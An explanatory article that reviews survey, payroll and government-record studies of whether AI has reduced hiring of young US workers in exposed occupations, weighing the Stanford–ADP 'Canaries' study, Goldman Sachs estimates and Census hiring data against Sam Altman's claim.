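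The CPS interviews the same people for several months, so Atkinson and Yamco could also trace the source of the decline. They found the change among people entering the labor force, for example from university. The proportion of young entrants who went straight into a highly exposed job fell by more than three percentage points from its peak in November 2023, while the proportion entering the least exposed jobs held steady. Atkinson and Yamco did not find this pattern in earlier business cycles. Young workers in exposed jobs were not becoming unemployed more often than before, and young people who had lost such jobs were finding work at about the same rate as other unemployed people.

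The researchers calculate that even if everyone missing from these jobs had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be only 0.1 percentage points higher. They also warn that education or some other factor related to AI exposure could be the real cause. Their most exposed third includes more than the office jobs Altman was talking about. Its three most common occupations are supervisors of retail sales workers, secretaries and administrative assistants, and customer service representatives.

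Anthropic's study found a similar change among people aged 22 to 25. Massenkoff and McCrory counted how many of them reported a job they had not held the month before. Each month, about 2 percent started a job in an occupation with no exposure, and that rate remained stable. In 2024, the monthly rate for highly exposed occupations fell behind by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, job starts in highly exposed occupations were 14 percent below their 2022 level, a decline that is only just statistically significant. The study found no such decline among workers over 25.

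The chart showing this result originally had the labels of the two groups swapped, so anyone using an early copy may have drawn the opposite conclusion. Anthropic corrected it on 8 March 2026, according to TechInformed.

Massenkoff and McCrory caution that the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken other ones or gone back to university, and that surveys often record job changes inaccurately. Hiring was also unusually strong in 2022, so part of the 14 percent decline may be a return to normal.

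Still, both studies suggest that the problem is reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Neither contradicts Altman if he meant only that employers have not dismissed many junior staff because of AI, but both are weak evidence against his statement if he also meant that beginners can get these jobs as easily as before.

EPI, by contrast, concludes in its series on the class of 2026 that AI is probably not the main cause of the rise in unemployment among young people. It used a composite of the exposure measures from six studies, on which zero is the average for all occupations. Graduates aged 22 to 27 averaged 1.00 and people of the same age without a degree averaged −0.61, yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over two to three years.

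That argument is evidence against a large effect on graduates in general. It is weaker evidence against a decline in certain occupations, because an average for all graduates can hide one. EPI also reports that 85 percent of young graduates work in occupational groups that have grown strongly since 2023. But the growth figures cover workers of all ages, so they don't show that beginners got the new jobs. The fastest-growing group was services, which employs one young graduate in eight and is not the career most of them studied for.

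### Programmers

A study of one highly exposed occupation can avoid some of this averaging. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) chose programming because computer and mathematical occupations account for more than a third of Claude queries but only 3.4 percent of the workforce. They used O*NET's ratings of programming skill to identify the relevant occupations, which employ about 3.7 percent of US workers, and followed them in the CPS.

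The number of coders grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1 percent a year since. In the industries that rely most on coders, growth has stopped.

Part of this could have happened without AI, since almost a third of coders work in one industry, computer systems design, and a bad year there would slow their employment whatever tools they used. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how fast coder employment would have grown if it had kept pace with the rest of the workforce in each industry:

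expected growth = sum over industries of (share of coders in the industry × growth of the industry's other employment)

Suppose half of all coders work for software contractors, whose other staff grows by 4 percent, and half work for banks, whose other staff does not grow. The expected growth in the number of coders is then 2 percent. If that number doesn't change, something specific to coders has reduced its growth by 2 percentage points.

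After this adjustment, Crane and Soto find that coder employment has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT. Over three years, the shortfall adds up to roughly 9 percent, even though there are more coders than in 2022. The slowdown remains when they leave out 2022 and 2023, which matters because nobody knows exactly when AI should have started to affect hiring.

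The adjustment shows that employment in coding, one of the occupations most exposed to AI, has weakened by more than trends in the industries that employ coders can explain. Total employment figures would not reveal this. But the adjustment cannot rule out a shock that hit coders in every industry at once, such as employers correcting for hiring too many of them during the pandemic. It also covers coders of all ages, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall fell on beginners.

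### Goldman Sachs' monthly estimate

Altman gave no number of lost jobs, but the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated in *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) that AI reduced US payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points.

Elsie Peng, the Goldman economist who wrote the underlying report, combined two scores for each occupation. One measures how far AI could displace workers. Economists at the International Monetary Fund developed the other, which measures how far AI complements workers because the job still needs human judgment or someone on site. Insurance claims clerks and bill collectors rank high for substitution, and judges and construction managers rank high for augmentation. *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the net loss as about 25,000 jobs a month lost to substitution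 minus about 9,000 gained where AI augments workers.

Peng estimated this figure from a regression, a statistical estimate of how labor-market outcomes vary with the two scores, so it could also reflect other causes that affect the same occupations. The figure includes jobs that employers never created, so "cutting" in Lichtenberg's headline is too narrow. Goldman thinks the true loss is probably smaller, because the estimate does not fully capture hiring to build data centers or the extra demand from higher productivity.

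By the end of May 2026, Goldman had lowered its estimate to about 11,000 a month. In *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes the improvement mainly to data center construction, which was adding about 9,000 jobs a month. Those jobs go to electricians and builders, so they improve the national total but don't replace entry-level office jobs. Joseph Briggs, another Goldman economist, later gave a range of 10,000 to 15,000 a month, according to the Miami Herald.

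A loss of 16,000 jobs a month adds up to 192,000 a year, or about 0.13 percent of the 148 million jobs in OpenAI's study. Massenkoff and McCrory's test probably couldn't detect a loss of that size, so their result doesn't contradict Goldman's. Even if all 25,000 jobs lost to substitution each month were entry-level office jobs, the annual total would be 300,000, far fewer than the half of all such jobs that Amodei warned about.

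Goldman gives no separate total for beginners, though it believes the losses fall mostly on them. In the occupations where AI is most likely to replace workers, the unemployment gap between workers under 30 and those aged 31 to 50 is wider than it was before the pandemic. But the later update found only a slight correlation between an industry's AI adoption and unemployment among its workers under 30, and the unemployment rate for young technology workers had moved back in line with the rate for all technology workers.

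### Why the results differ

Most of these studies use the same survey, but they ask it different things.

| Study | Ages | Period | How it ranks jobs | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | All | 2022 to early 2025 | Abilities that AI relates to | Unemployment | Up 0.30 points in most exposed jobs, 0.94 in least |
| SIEPR | All | 2022 to 2026 | Same score | Unemployment | Up 0.77 points in most exposed jobs, 0.85 in least |
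| Anthropic | All | Since November 2022 | Use of Claude at work | Unemployment | No significant difference |
| Anthropic | 22–25 | 2022 compared with later | Use of Claude at work | Starting a job | Down 14% in exposed jobs |
| Atkinson and Yamco | 20–24 | November 2022 to September 2025 | Tasks that AI could speed up | Employment share | Down from 16.4% to 15.5% in exposed jobs |
| EPI | 22–27 | Last two to three years | Composite of six studies | Unemployment | Similar rise with and without a degree |
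| Crane and Soto | All | Before and after November 2022 | Programming skill | Employment | Growth about 3 points a year slower |
| Goldman Sachs | All | Year to spring 2026 | Displacement and complementarity | Payroll growth | 16,000 fewer jobs a month |

Studies of unemployment tend to find no link with AI exposure, while the signs of weakness appear in data on employment and job starts. We would expect this pattern if employers were hiring fewer beginners without dismissing anyone. Massenkoff and McCrory put unemployment first because it matters more for judging hardship, but it is a poor measure of how many entry-level jobs exist.

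The results also depend on which exposure score is used. Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated their analysis using five scores from four research papers. With three of the scores, they found no detectable difference in unemployment between the most exposed workers and everyone else. With the other two, unemployment rose by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points more among the most exposed workers.

One of those two is a version of the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judged the tasks. The version in which people judged the same tasks by the same rules showed no detectable difference, so the result is fragile because it depends on who rated the tasks. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* notes that the Stanford payroll study relies mainly on the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and recommends testing the study's finding with other scores.

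Crane and Soto compared the occupations that rank highest on two popular scores, the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and a measure of actual Claude use. Each group covered roughly a fifth of employment, and only about half of the jobs in either group were also in the other. Clerical work explains some of the disagreement, since, according to Brookings, several office occupations rank high for what AI could do but low for how much people use it.

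Such disagreement can hide a real effect. Suppose AI eliminated 10 percent of the jobs in the occupations that rank highest for use of Claude, and none elsewhere. Based on Crane and Soto's figures, a researcher who sorted occupations by the other score would find that jobs fell 5.0 percent in the top group and 1.1 percent in the rest, a gap of 3.9 points instead of 10.

### How small a decline the CPS can detect

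The CPS is large enough to measure national unemployment precisely, but not employment in a narrow age group within one exposure quintile. Atkinson and Yamco put the sample at around 100,000 people. If about 60,000 of them are working or looking for work, the 9 percent aged 20 to 24 number about 5,400. The four-year age group from 22 to 25 would have about 4,300 people, of whom perhaps 4,000 have jobs. If a fifth of those work in the most exposed quintile, the survey reaches about 800 such workers a month.

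Chance affects how many such people turn up in a sample. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation, and for a count of *n* people it is roughly 1 ÷ √*n* of the count, or 3.5 percent for 800. To find a relative decline, a researcher needs four counts: exposed workers before and after, and a comparison group before and after. If each count is about 800, the standard error of the result is

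√(1/800 + 1/800 + 1/800 + 1/800) = 0.071, or 7.1 percent

Researchers usually call a decline significant only if it is at least about twice its standard error, which here means almost 14 percent. If employment in exposed jobs really fell by 10 percent relative to the comparison group, a test based on two monthly surveys would detect it only about three times in ten. The true chance is somewhat lower because the CPS interviews whole households in selected areas, and people who live together or near each other tend to have similar jobs.

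Combining a year of monthly surveys yields only about 3.4 times as many different people as one month, because each household takes part for four months, drops out for eight and returns for four more. If repeat interviews add no information, the smallest decline that would count as significant is about 7.5 percent. The combined surveys would then usually detect a 10 percent fall but miss a 5 percent one. Annual averages also blur the date when a decline began, so they are little use for checking whether it started before ChatGPT.

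By the same rough method, the 5.5 percent decline that Atkinson and Yamco found is about two standard errors, before allowing for the similarity between neighbors, so it might be chance. Noahpinion, writing about the Stanford study, objects that some group of workers will do a little worse than the rest in any three-year period, and that researchers shouldn't attribute each such case to AI. This objection has less force against the Dallas Fed article, because the Stanford study singled out young workers in exposed jobs before Atkinson and Yamco looked at them. Anthropic's finding on job starts adds some support, but less than a separate survey would, because an unusual sample of CPS respondents could have affected both results.

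## Payroll records of young workers in exposed jobs

A payroll company has a record of everyone its clients pay, so its data can follow small groups that the CPS barely reaches. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the Stanford study that seems to contradict Altman, uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million US workers. The three economists first released it in August 2025, and their August 2026 revision extends the data to June 2026. The title refers to the canaries miners carried because bad air would harm the birds first. The economists think beginners in exposed jobs could give a similar early warning about AI.

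In the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen count only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in the CPS in a given month. Their ADP sample has 250,000 to 350,000 workers of that age every month. If each group in a comparison contained a fifth of 300,000 young workers, the rough calculation that gave a standard error of 7.1 percent for the CPS would give 0.8 percent. Sampling error is therefore a minor problem here. Which firms are in the sample and how ADP classifies their jobs matter more.

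### How the study sorts firms and jobs

The main sample includes only firms with earnings records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It covers their full-time employees under 70, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. The restriction prevents an employer that switched to another payroll company from looking like one that had dismissed its whole staff.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by 6.3 percent in the balanced panel but fell by 3.7 percent in the unrestricted sample, while the official count of US payroll jobs rose by 3.1 percent. Employment in the panel grew faster than it did nationally, probably because the panel contains only firms that survived. The paper reports that the pattern among young workers looks similar in both samples.

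ADP's researchers assign more than 7,000 standardized job titles to official occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then give each occupation an exposure score, mainly using ratings that Eloundou and colleagues produced with GPT-4, and divide the occupations into quintiles. The quintiles contain about the same number of occupations but different numbers of workers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the main results monthly, the most exposed quintile accounted for 38.3 percent of employment in its sample in November 2022 and the least exposed for 6.4 percent.

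The most exposed quintile includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers and receptionists. Financial analysts, graphic designers and hotel desk clerks are in the second most exposed quintile, and nurses, teachers, cashiers and cleaners are in the three least exposed. Young workers in the top two quintiles are therefore a reasonable stand-in for the people Altman was talking about. However, the largest occupation in the most exposed quintile is chief executive, ahead of customer service representative. A sample of roughly 25,000 firms can't plausibly have that many chief executives, so ADP must be misclassifying some vague management titles. Few 22-year-olds are likely to have such titles, but the job codes are still approximate.

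About 30 percent of the records have no job title. Where possible, the authors fill the gap with the worker's most recent occupation or, failing that, the next one on record. They conclude that this choice does not drive their findings. The decline appears either way, but filling the gaps makes it larger. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed quintile in June 2026 was 12 percent below its November 2022 level with the gaps filled, and 8 percent below without. One possible reason is that later records can supply an occupation for someone who had no title in 2022, but not yet for someone hired in the spring of 2026. These missing recruits would lower the recent count in less exposed jobs too, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference between more and less exposed jobs.

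### The 19 percent shortfall

The paper presents its results as six facts. The first, which agrees with Altman's statement, is that the data show no widespread job displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment across all ages rose by about 6 percent in the panel and by about 4 percent in the most exposed quintile.

The result that made the study famous concerns workers aged 22 to 25. Over the same period, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If it had kept pace in the exposed jobs, it would have reached 110 percent of its starting level instead of 89 percent:

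kept-pace shortfall = 1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.19, or 19 percent

About 57 percent of young workers in the sample held jobs in the two quintiles most exposed to AI in November 2022. The figures below are per 1,000 young workers at the start.

| | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed quintiles | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Three least exposed quintiles | 430 | 473 | 473 |
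| All | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

The shortfall is 120 jobs out of 627. Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell by 63, and the other 57 jobs reflect growth that occurred elsewhere but not in these occupations. Saying that 19 percent of these jobs had vanished would therefore nearly double the actual fall. Total employment of young workers fell by about 2 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss.

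Even the smaller number is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement, because it is an absolute fall in employment that did not occur among young workers in less exposed jobs or experienced workers in the same occupations. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10 percent after 2022.

Such a fall is almost invisible in the totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the dashboard's sample in November 2022, so the loss comes to

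0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11 = 0.0046, or 0.46 percent of all employment

The whole panel grew by more than ten times as much, which is why the study finds both a serious setback for one group and no sign of mass displacement.

The decline is also spread over many occupations. Early-career employment rose in about 60 percent of occupations in the least exposed quintile but in only about 30 percent of those in the most exposed. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20 percent between its peak in late 2022 and September 2025, according to the 2025 version. Employment of young customer service representatives also fell, while employment of young home health aides grew faster than that of older aides.

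To check the pattern by age, the paper compares employment growth in individual occupations, weighting larger ones more heavily and using firms that can be tracked back to January 2018. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, with a standard error of 3.6 points. The gap was about 5 points for those aged 26 to 30, too small to distinguish from chance, and practically zero for those aged 35 to 40.

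Brynjolfsson and colleagues also address Noahpinion's objection that the finding might depend on one exposure score. They repeat the analysis with five other scores, including the Felten score that Eckhardt and Goldschlag use in their unemployment comparison. With each one, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell by 10 to 13 percent. The pattern also holds outside the technology industry. In the panel that starts in 2021, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles is 19.3 points, compared with 16.6 points without technology firms and 19.0 without computer occupations.

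None of this shows that AI caused the fall, and the authors don't say it did. Controlling for interest rates or remote work makes little difference to the gap, but controlling for education cuts it by half or more. Employment trends in exposed and other occupations also differed before ChatGPT was released.

### Why the headline figure changed

The study's headline figure was 13 percent in August 2025, 16 percent in November 2025 and 19 percent in August 2026. The first two figures use a different measure from the third, one that is no longer the study's headline measure, so the three together are not evidence of steady acceleration.

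The earlier measure compared young workers within the same firm. It comes from a regression of this form:

log of expected employment = (firm and quintile) + (firm and month) + (quintile and month)

The first term allows each firm to have its own mix of jobs. The second accounts for anything that affects all of a firm's young workers equally in a given month, such as the loss of a big customer. The last measures how employment in exposed jobs changed compared with the least exposed jobs in the same firms.

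Suppose an insurer employs 40 young claims clerks and 20 young cleaners. If it loses business and cuts both groups by a quarter, the regression shows no effect of exposure. If it cuts the clerks to 30 and keeps all the cleaners, the regression shows that the number of clerks fell by a quarter relative to the number of cleaners.

This test is useful because it rules out the possibility that exposed young people just happened to work for firms that were doing badly. However, its estimate for the most exposed quintile has shrunk considerably. In August 2025, the estimated relative decline was 11.7 log points for that quintile and 10.5 for the fourth. (For small changes, a log point is roughly a percent.) The current data match job codes to exposure scores more accurately and fill in missing codes. Under the same rules about which firms to include, they give 5.3 log points for the most exposed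 quintile, which is no longer statistically significant, and 12.8 for the fourth. Looser rules that include more firms give 6.8 and 11.3 log points, both significant.

The estimate for the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by about half, even though the new data cover almost another year in which the overall gap widened. If AI exposure were driving the decline, we would also expect the fifth quintile to do worse than the fourth, but within firms it seems to do better. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) acknowledges that the sensitivity raises "legitimate questions" about AI's role and about how far the results apply outside the sample.

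The 2025 headline figure, the 16 percent decline in the abstract, was also slightly too high. The November 2025 version gives a decline of 15 log points, which is a fall of about 14 percent. The 16 percent appears to be the same gap expressed as a percentage increase from the level in the exposed jobs.

The kept-pace shortfall, which can be calculated without a regression, widened from 15 percent with data to July 2025 to 19 percent with data to June 2026. But it combines changes within firms with differences between firms. The within-firm estimates suggest a relative decline of perhaps 7 to 11 percent. Some of the remainder may come from young office workers being more likely to work for firms that cut back on young staff of every kind. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give a reliable estimate of that part, because the two come from different sets of firms.

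### Fewer hires, without more departures

ADP's records show who works for which firm each month, so the authors can see how hiring and separations each contributed to the fall in the number of young workers. They count a hire when someone appears at a firm where they were not employed the month before, and a separation when someone no longer appears at a firm where they were. They total each over twelve months and divide by the group's headcount at the start of that period.

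Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have fallen for all ages and at all levels of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, the opposite of what we would see if employers were dismissing beginners and replacing them with AI. The hiring rates of the two groups moved apart instead. The rates at which workers switched occupations or aged out of the group did not change enough to explain the divergence.

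This matches the CPS studies by Atkinson and Yamco and by Anthropic. It is stronger evidence than either because it comes from a much larger sample and doesn't rely on people describing their jobs accurately in an interview. The ADP records support Altman on dismissals, but they also show that fewer of these jobs are open to new graduates.

Hiring depends partly on separations, as the authors point out, because an employer whose junior staff stay longer has fewer vacancies to fill. Suppose a firm with 100 juniors used to lose and replace 30 a year. If only 22 now leave, it can cut hiring from 30 to 22 without reducing its headcount. If it hired only 12, its junior staff would shrink by 10. In the ADP sample, hiring of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen below the level needed to maintain their numbers.

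A general slowdown in hiring might still hurt beginners in exposed jobs most, even if AI had no effect. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of the people in them start work at 22 or later. Someone who became a cook at 18 already has a job when a hiring freeze begins, while a future accountant is still at university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar divergence in occupations where few workers have degrees, and among people aged 18 to 21, whose hiring rates should differ less between exposed and other jobs. The results for the younger group are more volatile because it has fewer workers, but the evidence from occupations with few graduates answers this objection well.

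### Where AI takes over tasks

The study uses Anthropic's published data on Claude conversations to check whether the losses are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, as we would expect if AI caused them. Claude sorts the conversations. Use counts as automating when someone hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document, or keeps pasting in error messages until a program works. It counts as complementary when someone asks for an explanation, has their own work checked or refines a draft with Claude.

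The authors then estimate how each kind of use, and the overall amount of use, relates to an occupation's employment growth when all three are in the same regression. The table gives the difference in growth, in percentage points, associated with one standard deviation more of each kind of use. (A standard deviation is a measure of how far occupations typically lie from the average.)

| Age | Automating use | Complementary use |
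|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

The relationship between automating use and employment is strong for the youngest workers and weakens steadily with age. In newer Claude data from September 2025 to April 2026, the figure for the youngest workers is −8.4. Complementary use has no statistically significant relationship with young workers' employment in either dataset, but it is associated with modest employment gains for workers over 40.

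This result is the hardest in the study to explain as an ordinary slump in office hiring, and the study presents it as its most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting employment. The abstract describes jobs with complementary AI use as "flat or rising", which is a little too positive for beginners. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds no clear relationship between complementary use and early-career employment, so such use seems not to be associated with losses, but there is little sign that it creates junior jobs.

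Automating use could also be a marker for routine office work, which employers can send abroad or give to ordinary software, as they did before ChatGPT. People may find this kind of work easiest to hand over to Claude. Accountants and receptionists are among the larger occupations in the top category, and maintenance workers and nursing assistants are in the lowest. Overall Claude use is also far higher in occupations with more automating use, averaging 0.73 percent of conversations per occupation in the highest category and 0.05 percent in the lowest. Including overall use in the regression helps account for this difference, and the authors get similar results after dropping occupations in which hardly anyone uses Claude.

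They would ideally compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not, but ADP makes its clients anonymous, so they instead group states by how much residents use Claude relative to the size of the labor force. In the states with the heaviest use, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19 percent, and the decline was smallest in the states with the lightest use. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but the evidence is fairly weak because states with heavy Claude use probably differ in their industries too. By region, the same group's employment fell by about 21 percent in the West, 13 percent in the Northeast, 9 percent in the Midwest and 7 percent in the South.

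The paper suggests that AI might take over a beginner's work and not a senior colleague's in the same occupation because the two rely on different kinds of knowledge. Language models are good at codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and worse at tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and from seeing many real cases. For example, a new accountant knows the rules, but one with fifteen years' experience also knows which client's figures need a second look.

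To test the idea, the authors had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, read descriptions of 7,514 job titles and score each from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge and for tacit knowledge. Early-career employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. After controlling for the share of graduates in an occupation, the result for older workers remains, but the early-career result is no longer statistically significant. That isn't surprising, since the instructions to the model define codified knowledge partly as what formal education can teach. For young workers, the test can therefore barely separate the authors' explanation from the simpler observation that jobs for graduates have done badly.

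### Pay has hardly moved

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay has so far followed a similar trend in more and less exposed jobs, at every age. If employers want fewer beginners, we might expect them to offer lower salaries as well, but that difference has not appeared in base pay.

Average pay rises when firms hire fewer beginners, so the paper also examines pay separately for people who stayed at the same firm and for new recruits. Among those who stayed, pay after inflation grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, for older workers as well as young ones. Starting pay for young recruits had no obvious relationship with exposure.

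Stable pay is mild evidence against one explanation unrelated to AI, which is that young people have lost interest in exposed occupations. If applicants had become scarce, employers would probably have had to raise starting salaries. But stable pay is weak evidence about demand, since firms are often reluctant to cut wages and may hire fewer people instead. ADP's base pay figures also leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs.

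### Does the sample represent the country?

ADP's clients are not a random selection of employers. Compared with the whole economy, the study's sample has a larger share of manufacturing, wholesale trade and jobs with high AI exposure, a smaller share of retail and hospitality, and very few firms with under 10 employees. To see how much these differences matter, the study compares its sample with the ACS, the large yearly household survey, for 2022 to 2024.

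Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed quintile fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but by only 2.2 points in the ACS. Sampling error can't explain the discrepancy, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the ACS runs from a shortfall of 5.5 points to a lead of 1.1. ADP's focus on full-time employees can't explain it either, because limiting the ACS to similar workers gives a shortfall of 1.9 points.

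The next table shows the comparison by sector. The gap is growth in the most exposed quintile minus growth in the least exposed, in percentage points.

| Sector | Share of young workers, ADP | Share of young workers, ACS | Gap, ADP | Gap, ACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 34.0% | 21.5% | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Goods-producing industries | 22.9% | 19.5% | −3.7 | +5.7 |
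| Trade, transportation and utilities | 18.1% | 20.8% | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 15.5% | 24.4% | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | 9.6% | 13.7% | −8.0 | −1.5 |

In professional, information and financial services, which include many of the jobs Altman had in mind, the two sources show similar falls in the number of young workers in the most exposed jobs, 8.0 percent in the ACS and 6.1 percent in ADP. Because the ACS is nationally representative, this is good evidence that the decline in these industries extends beyond ADP's clients.

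The ADP and ACS data differ most in education, health and public administration, mostly on the least exposed workers. The ADP data show their employment there growing by 14.6 percent, while the ACS data show it shrinking by 11.9 percent. Both sources show growth in the most exposed jobs, by 7.3 percent in ADP and 12.6 percent in the ACS.

Something similar holds for the economy as a whole. In every sector of the ADP sample, young people's employment in the least exposed jobs grew by between 11 and 17 percent. In the ACS, it grew by 0.1 percent overall. Subtracting a 13.2-point gap from the ADP growth puts employment in ADP's most exposed quintile between 2 percent below and 4 percent above its 2022 level by 2024. In the ACS, it was 1.8 percent below. The two sources therefore show roughly similar results for exposed jobs up to 2024 but differ on growth in the least exposed jobs. The kept-pace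 shortfall depends on that growth as much as on employment in the exposed jobs.

One likely reason is that firms in a balanced panel are survivors and grew faster than the country. The mix of industries matters less. If the five ADP sectors had the same shares of young workers as in the ACS, the gap would still be roughly 11 points. The Census Bureau also changed its population estimates for 2024, which affected how much weight each ACS respondent receives. Without weights, the ACS gap doubles to 4.7 points, which is still far short of 13.2.

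Brynjolfsson and colleagues are particularly concerned that jobs may have moved to firms outside the sample. If large, established companies hired fewer junior analysts while small or new ones hired more, the ADP panel would show only the loss. The researchers caution against applying the size of the gap to the whole economy.

No comparable check exists yet for the absolute fall of 11 percent. The latest ACS data are for 2024, when employment in the most exposed quintile was still close to its 2022 average in both sources. The 11 percent is measured from November 2022, which may have been a high starting point, but much of the decline in the ADP sample must have come in 2025 and 2026. Outsiders can't examine the individual records because they belong to ADP, but the Stanford lab publishes results by occupation. ADP also supports the lab financially and may review the paper to protect confidential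 information.

### Monthly readings

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP's research arm launched the Canaries Dashboard in June 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, presented it as tracking how AI is "eating entry-level work". The lab more cautiously describes the results as a correlation between AI exposure and employment, not a causal link. It also notes that, with the broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024, and that factors other than AI probably drove the earlier losses.

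ADP Research found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs was 4.3 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, while employment in the least exposed jobs had not changed. ADP's chief economist, Richardson, reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that the annual decline in highly exposed jobs slowed to 3 percent in July. Total employment of that age group was down 1.3 percent. Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 0.1 percent in highly exposed jobs and by 1.1 percent in the least exposed.

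One month of slower decline is weak evidence of recovery. The dashboard uses a moving five-year window, so the set of firms changes slightly with each update. The average decline for young workers in the most exposed quintile has been 3.8 percent a year since ChatGPT's release. July was also the 34th consecutive month with an annual decline, a run that began in October 2023. Each annual change shares eleven of its twelve months with the one before, so the run is less conclusive than it sounds, but it does rule out a brief dip.

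The dashboard also shows that young women have done worse than young men. About 44 percent of early-career women in the sample work in the most exposed quintile, compared with 32 percent of men. Since November 2022, women's employment in that quintile has fallen by 4.5 percent a year and men's by 2.5 percent. But young women have also done worse than young men in the least exposed jobs. In the dashboard's July 2026 update, young women's employment had fallen over the previous year by 5.4 percent in the most exposed quintile and 3.6 percent in the least exposed, so a difference in AI exposure cannot explain most of their recent losses.

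## Government records of hiring and unemployment claims

The ADP records don't show whether young people's office jobs disappeared or moved to employers outside the sample. Government records can help answer that, because nearly every US employer has to report its staff to the state. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Lee Tucker, an economist at the US Census Bureau, used these records to follow workers aged 22 to 24. Tucker found that hiring of this group in the industries most exposed to AI dropped right after ChatGPT's release.

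### The Quarterly Workforce Indicators

Every quarter, employers report each employee's pay to their state, which needs records of past earnings to administer unemployment insurance. The states send these wage records to the Census Bureau, which uses Social Security numbers to link people to their employers and takes some personal details from Social Security files (Beech, 2026, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*). The Bureau publishes tables made from the linked records as the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI). Its *National QWI (NQWI) Data* lists 32 measures, including employment, hires, separations and average earnings.

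*Worker Employment Change*, a guide to the indicators, defines a hire as someone who is on an employer's payroll this quarter but was not on it last quarter. A student who works in the same shop every summer therefore counts as a new hire each year.

The state unemployment insurance wage records behind the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) cover nearly all employees. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages*, which relies mainly on the same state insurance programs, covers more than 95 percent of US jobs. The wage records exclude independent contractors, so if a firm replaces a junior designer with a freelancer, the QWI show a lost job.

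The wage records identify the employer, and therefore the industry, but in most states they don't include the employee's occupation. The records of an accountant and a cleaner at the same accounting firm differ only in pay and personal details. Beech reports that a growing number of states now collect job titles. The national tables are also published four to six months late.

### Scoring an industry instead of a job

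Exposure scores describe occupations, so anyone using the QWI has to turn them into scores for industries. Tucker ranks industry-state cells, each of which is one industry in one state, such as insurance in Ohio. The usual way to score a group of workers like this is to average the scores of its occupations, weighted by the number of people in each:

exposure of a cell = sum over occupations of (share of the cell's workers × exposure score)

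Suppose half of the insurance workers in one state are clerks with a score of 0.8, 30 percent are sales agents with 0.5, and 20 percent are guards and cleaners with 0.1. The cell scores 0.57. In a neighboring state, insurers have only sales offices, and their workers are 20 percent clerks, 60 percent agents, and 20 percent guards and cleaners. That cell scores 0.48. Real industries also vary by state. The oil and gas business, for example, employs more coders and marketers in Texas than in Oklahoma, according to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*.

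Firms in a cell with a high exposure score don't necessarily use AI. *AI Exposure and Adoption Among U.S. Firms* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Haltiwanger, Foster, Stinson and colleagues, compares 14 exposure measures with firms' own answers about AI use. More exposed firms were more likely to use AI, but exposure explained only a modest share of the differences in adoption.

### An immediate drop in hiring

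Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth of cells fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, through spring 2025, according to a regression that adjusts for other differences between cells. Employment in less exposed industries stayed stable, so the decline does not just reflect growth elsewhere. Most of the decline came from a drop in hires. Young workers' earnings grew a little more slowly in the most exposed industries than in less exposed ones, and this small difference is consistent with the steady base pay in the ADP records.

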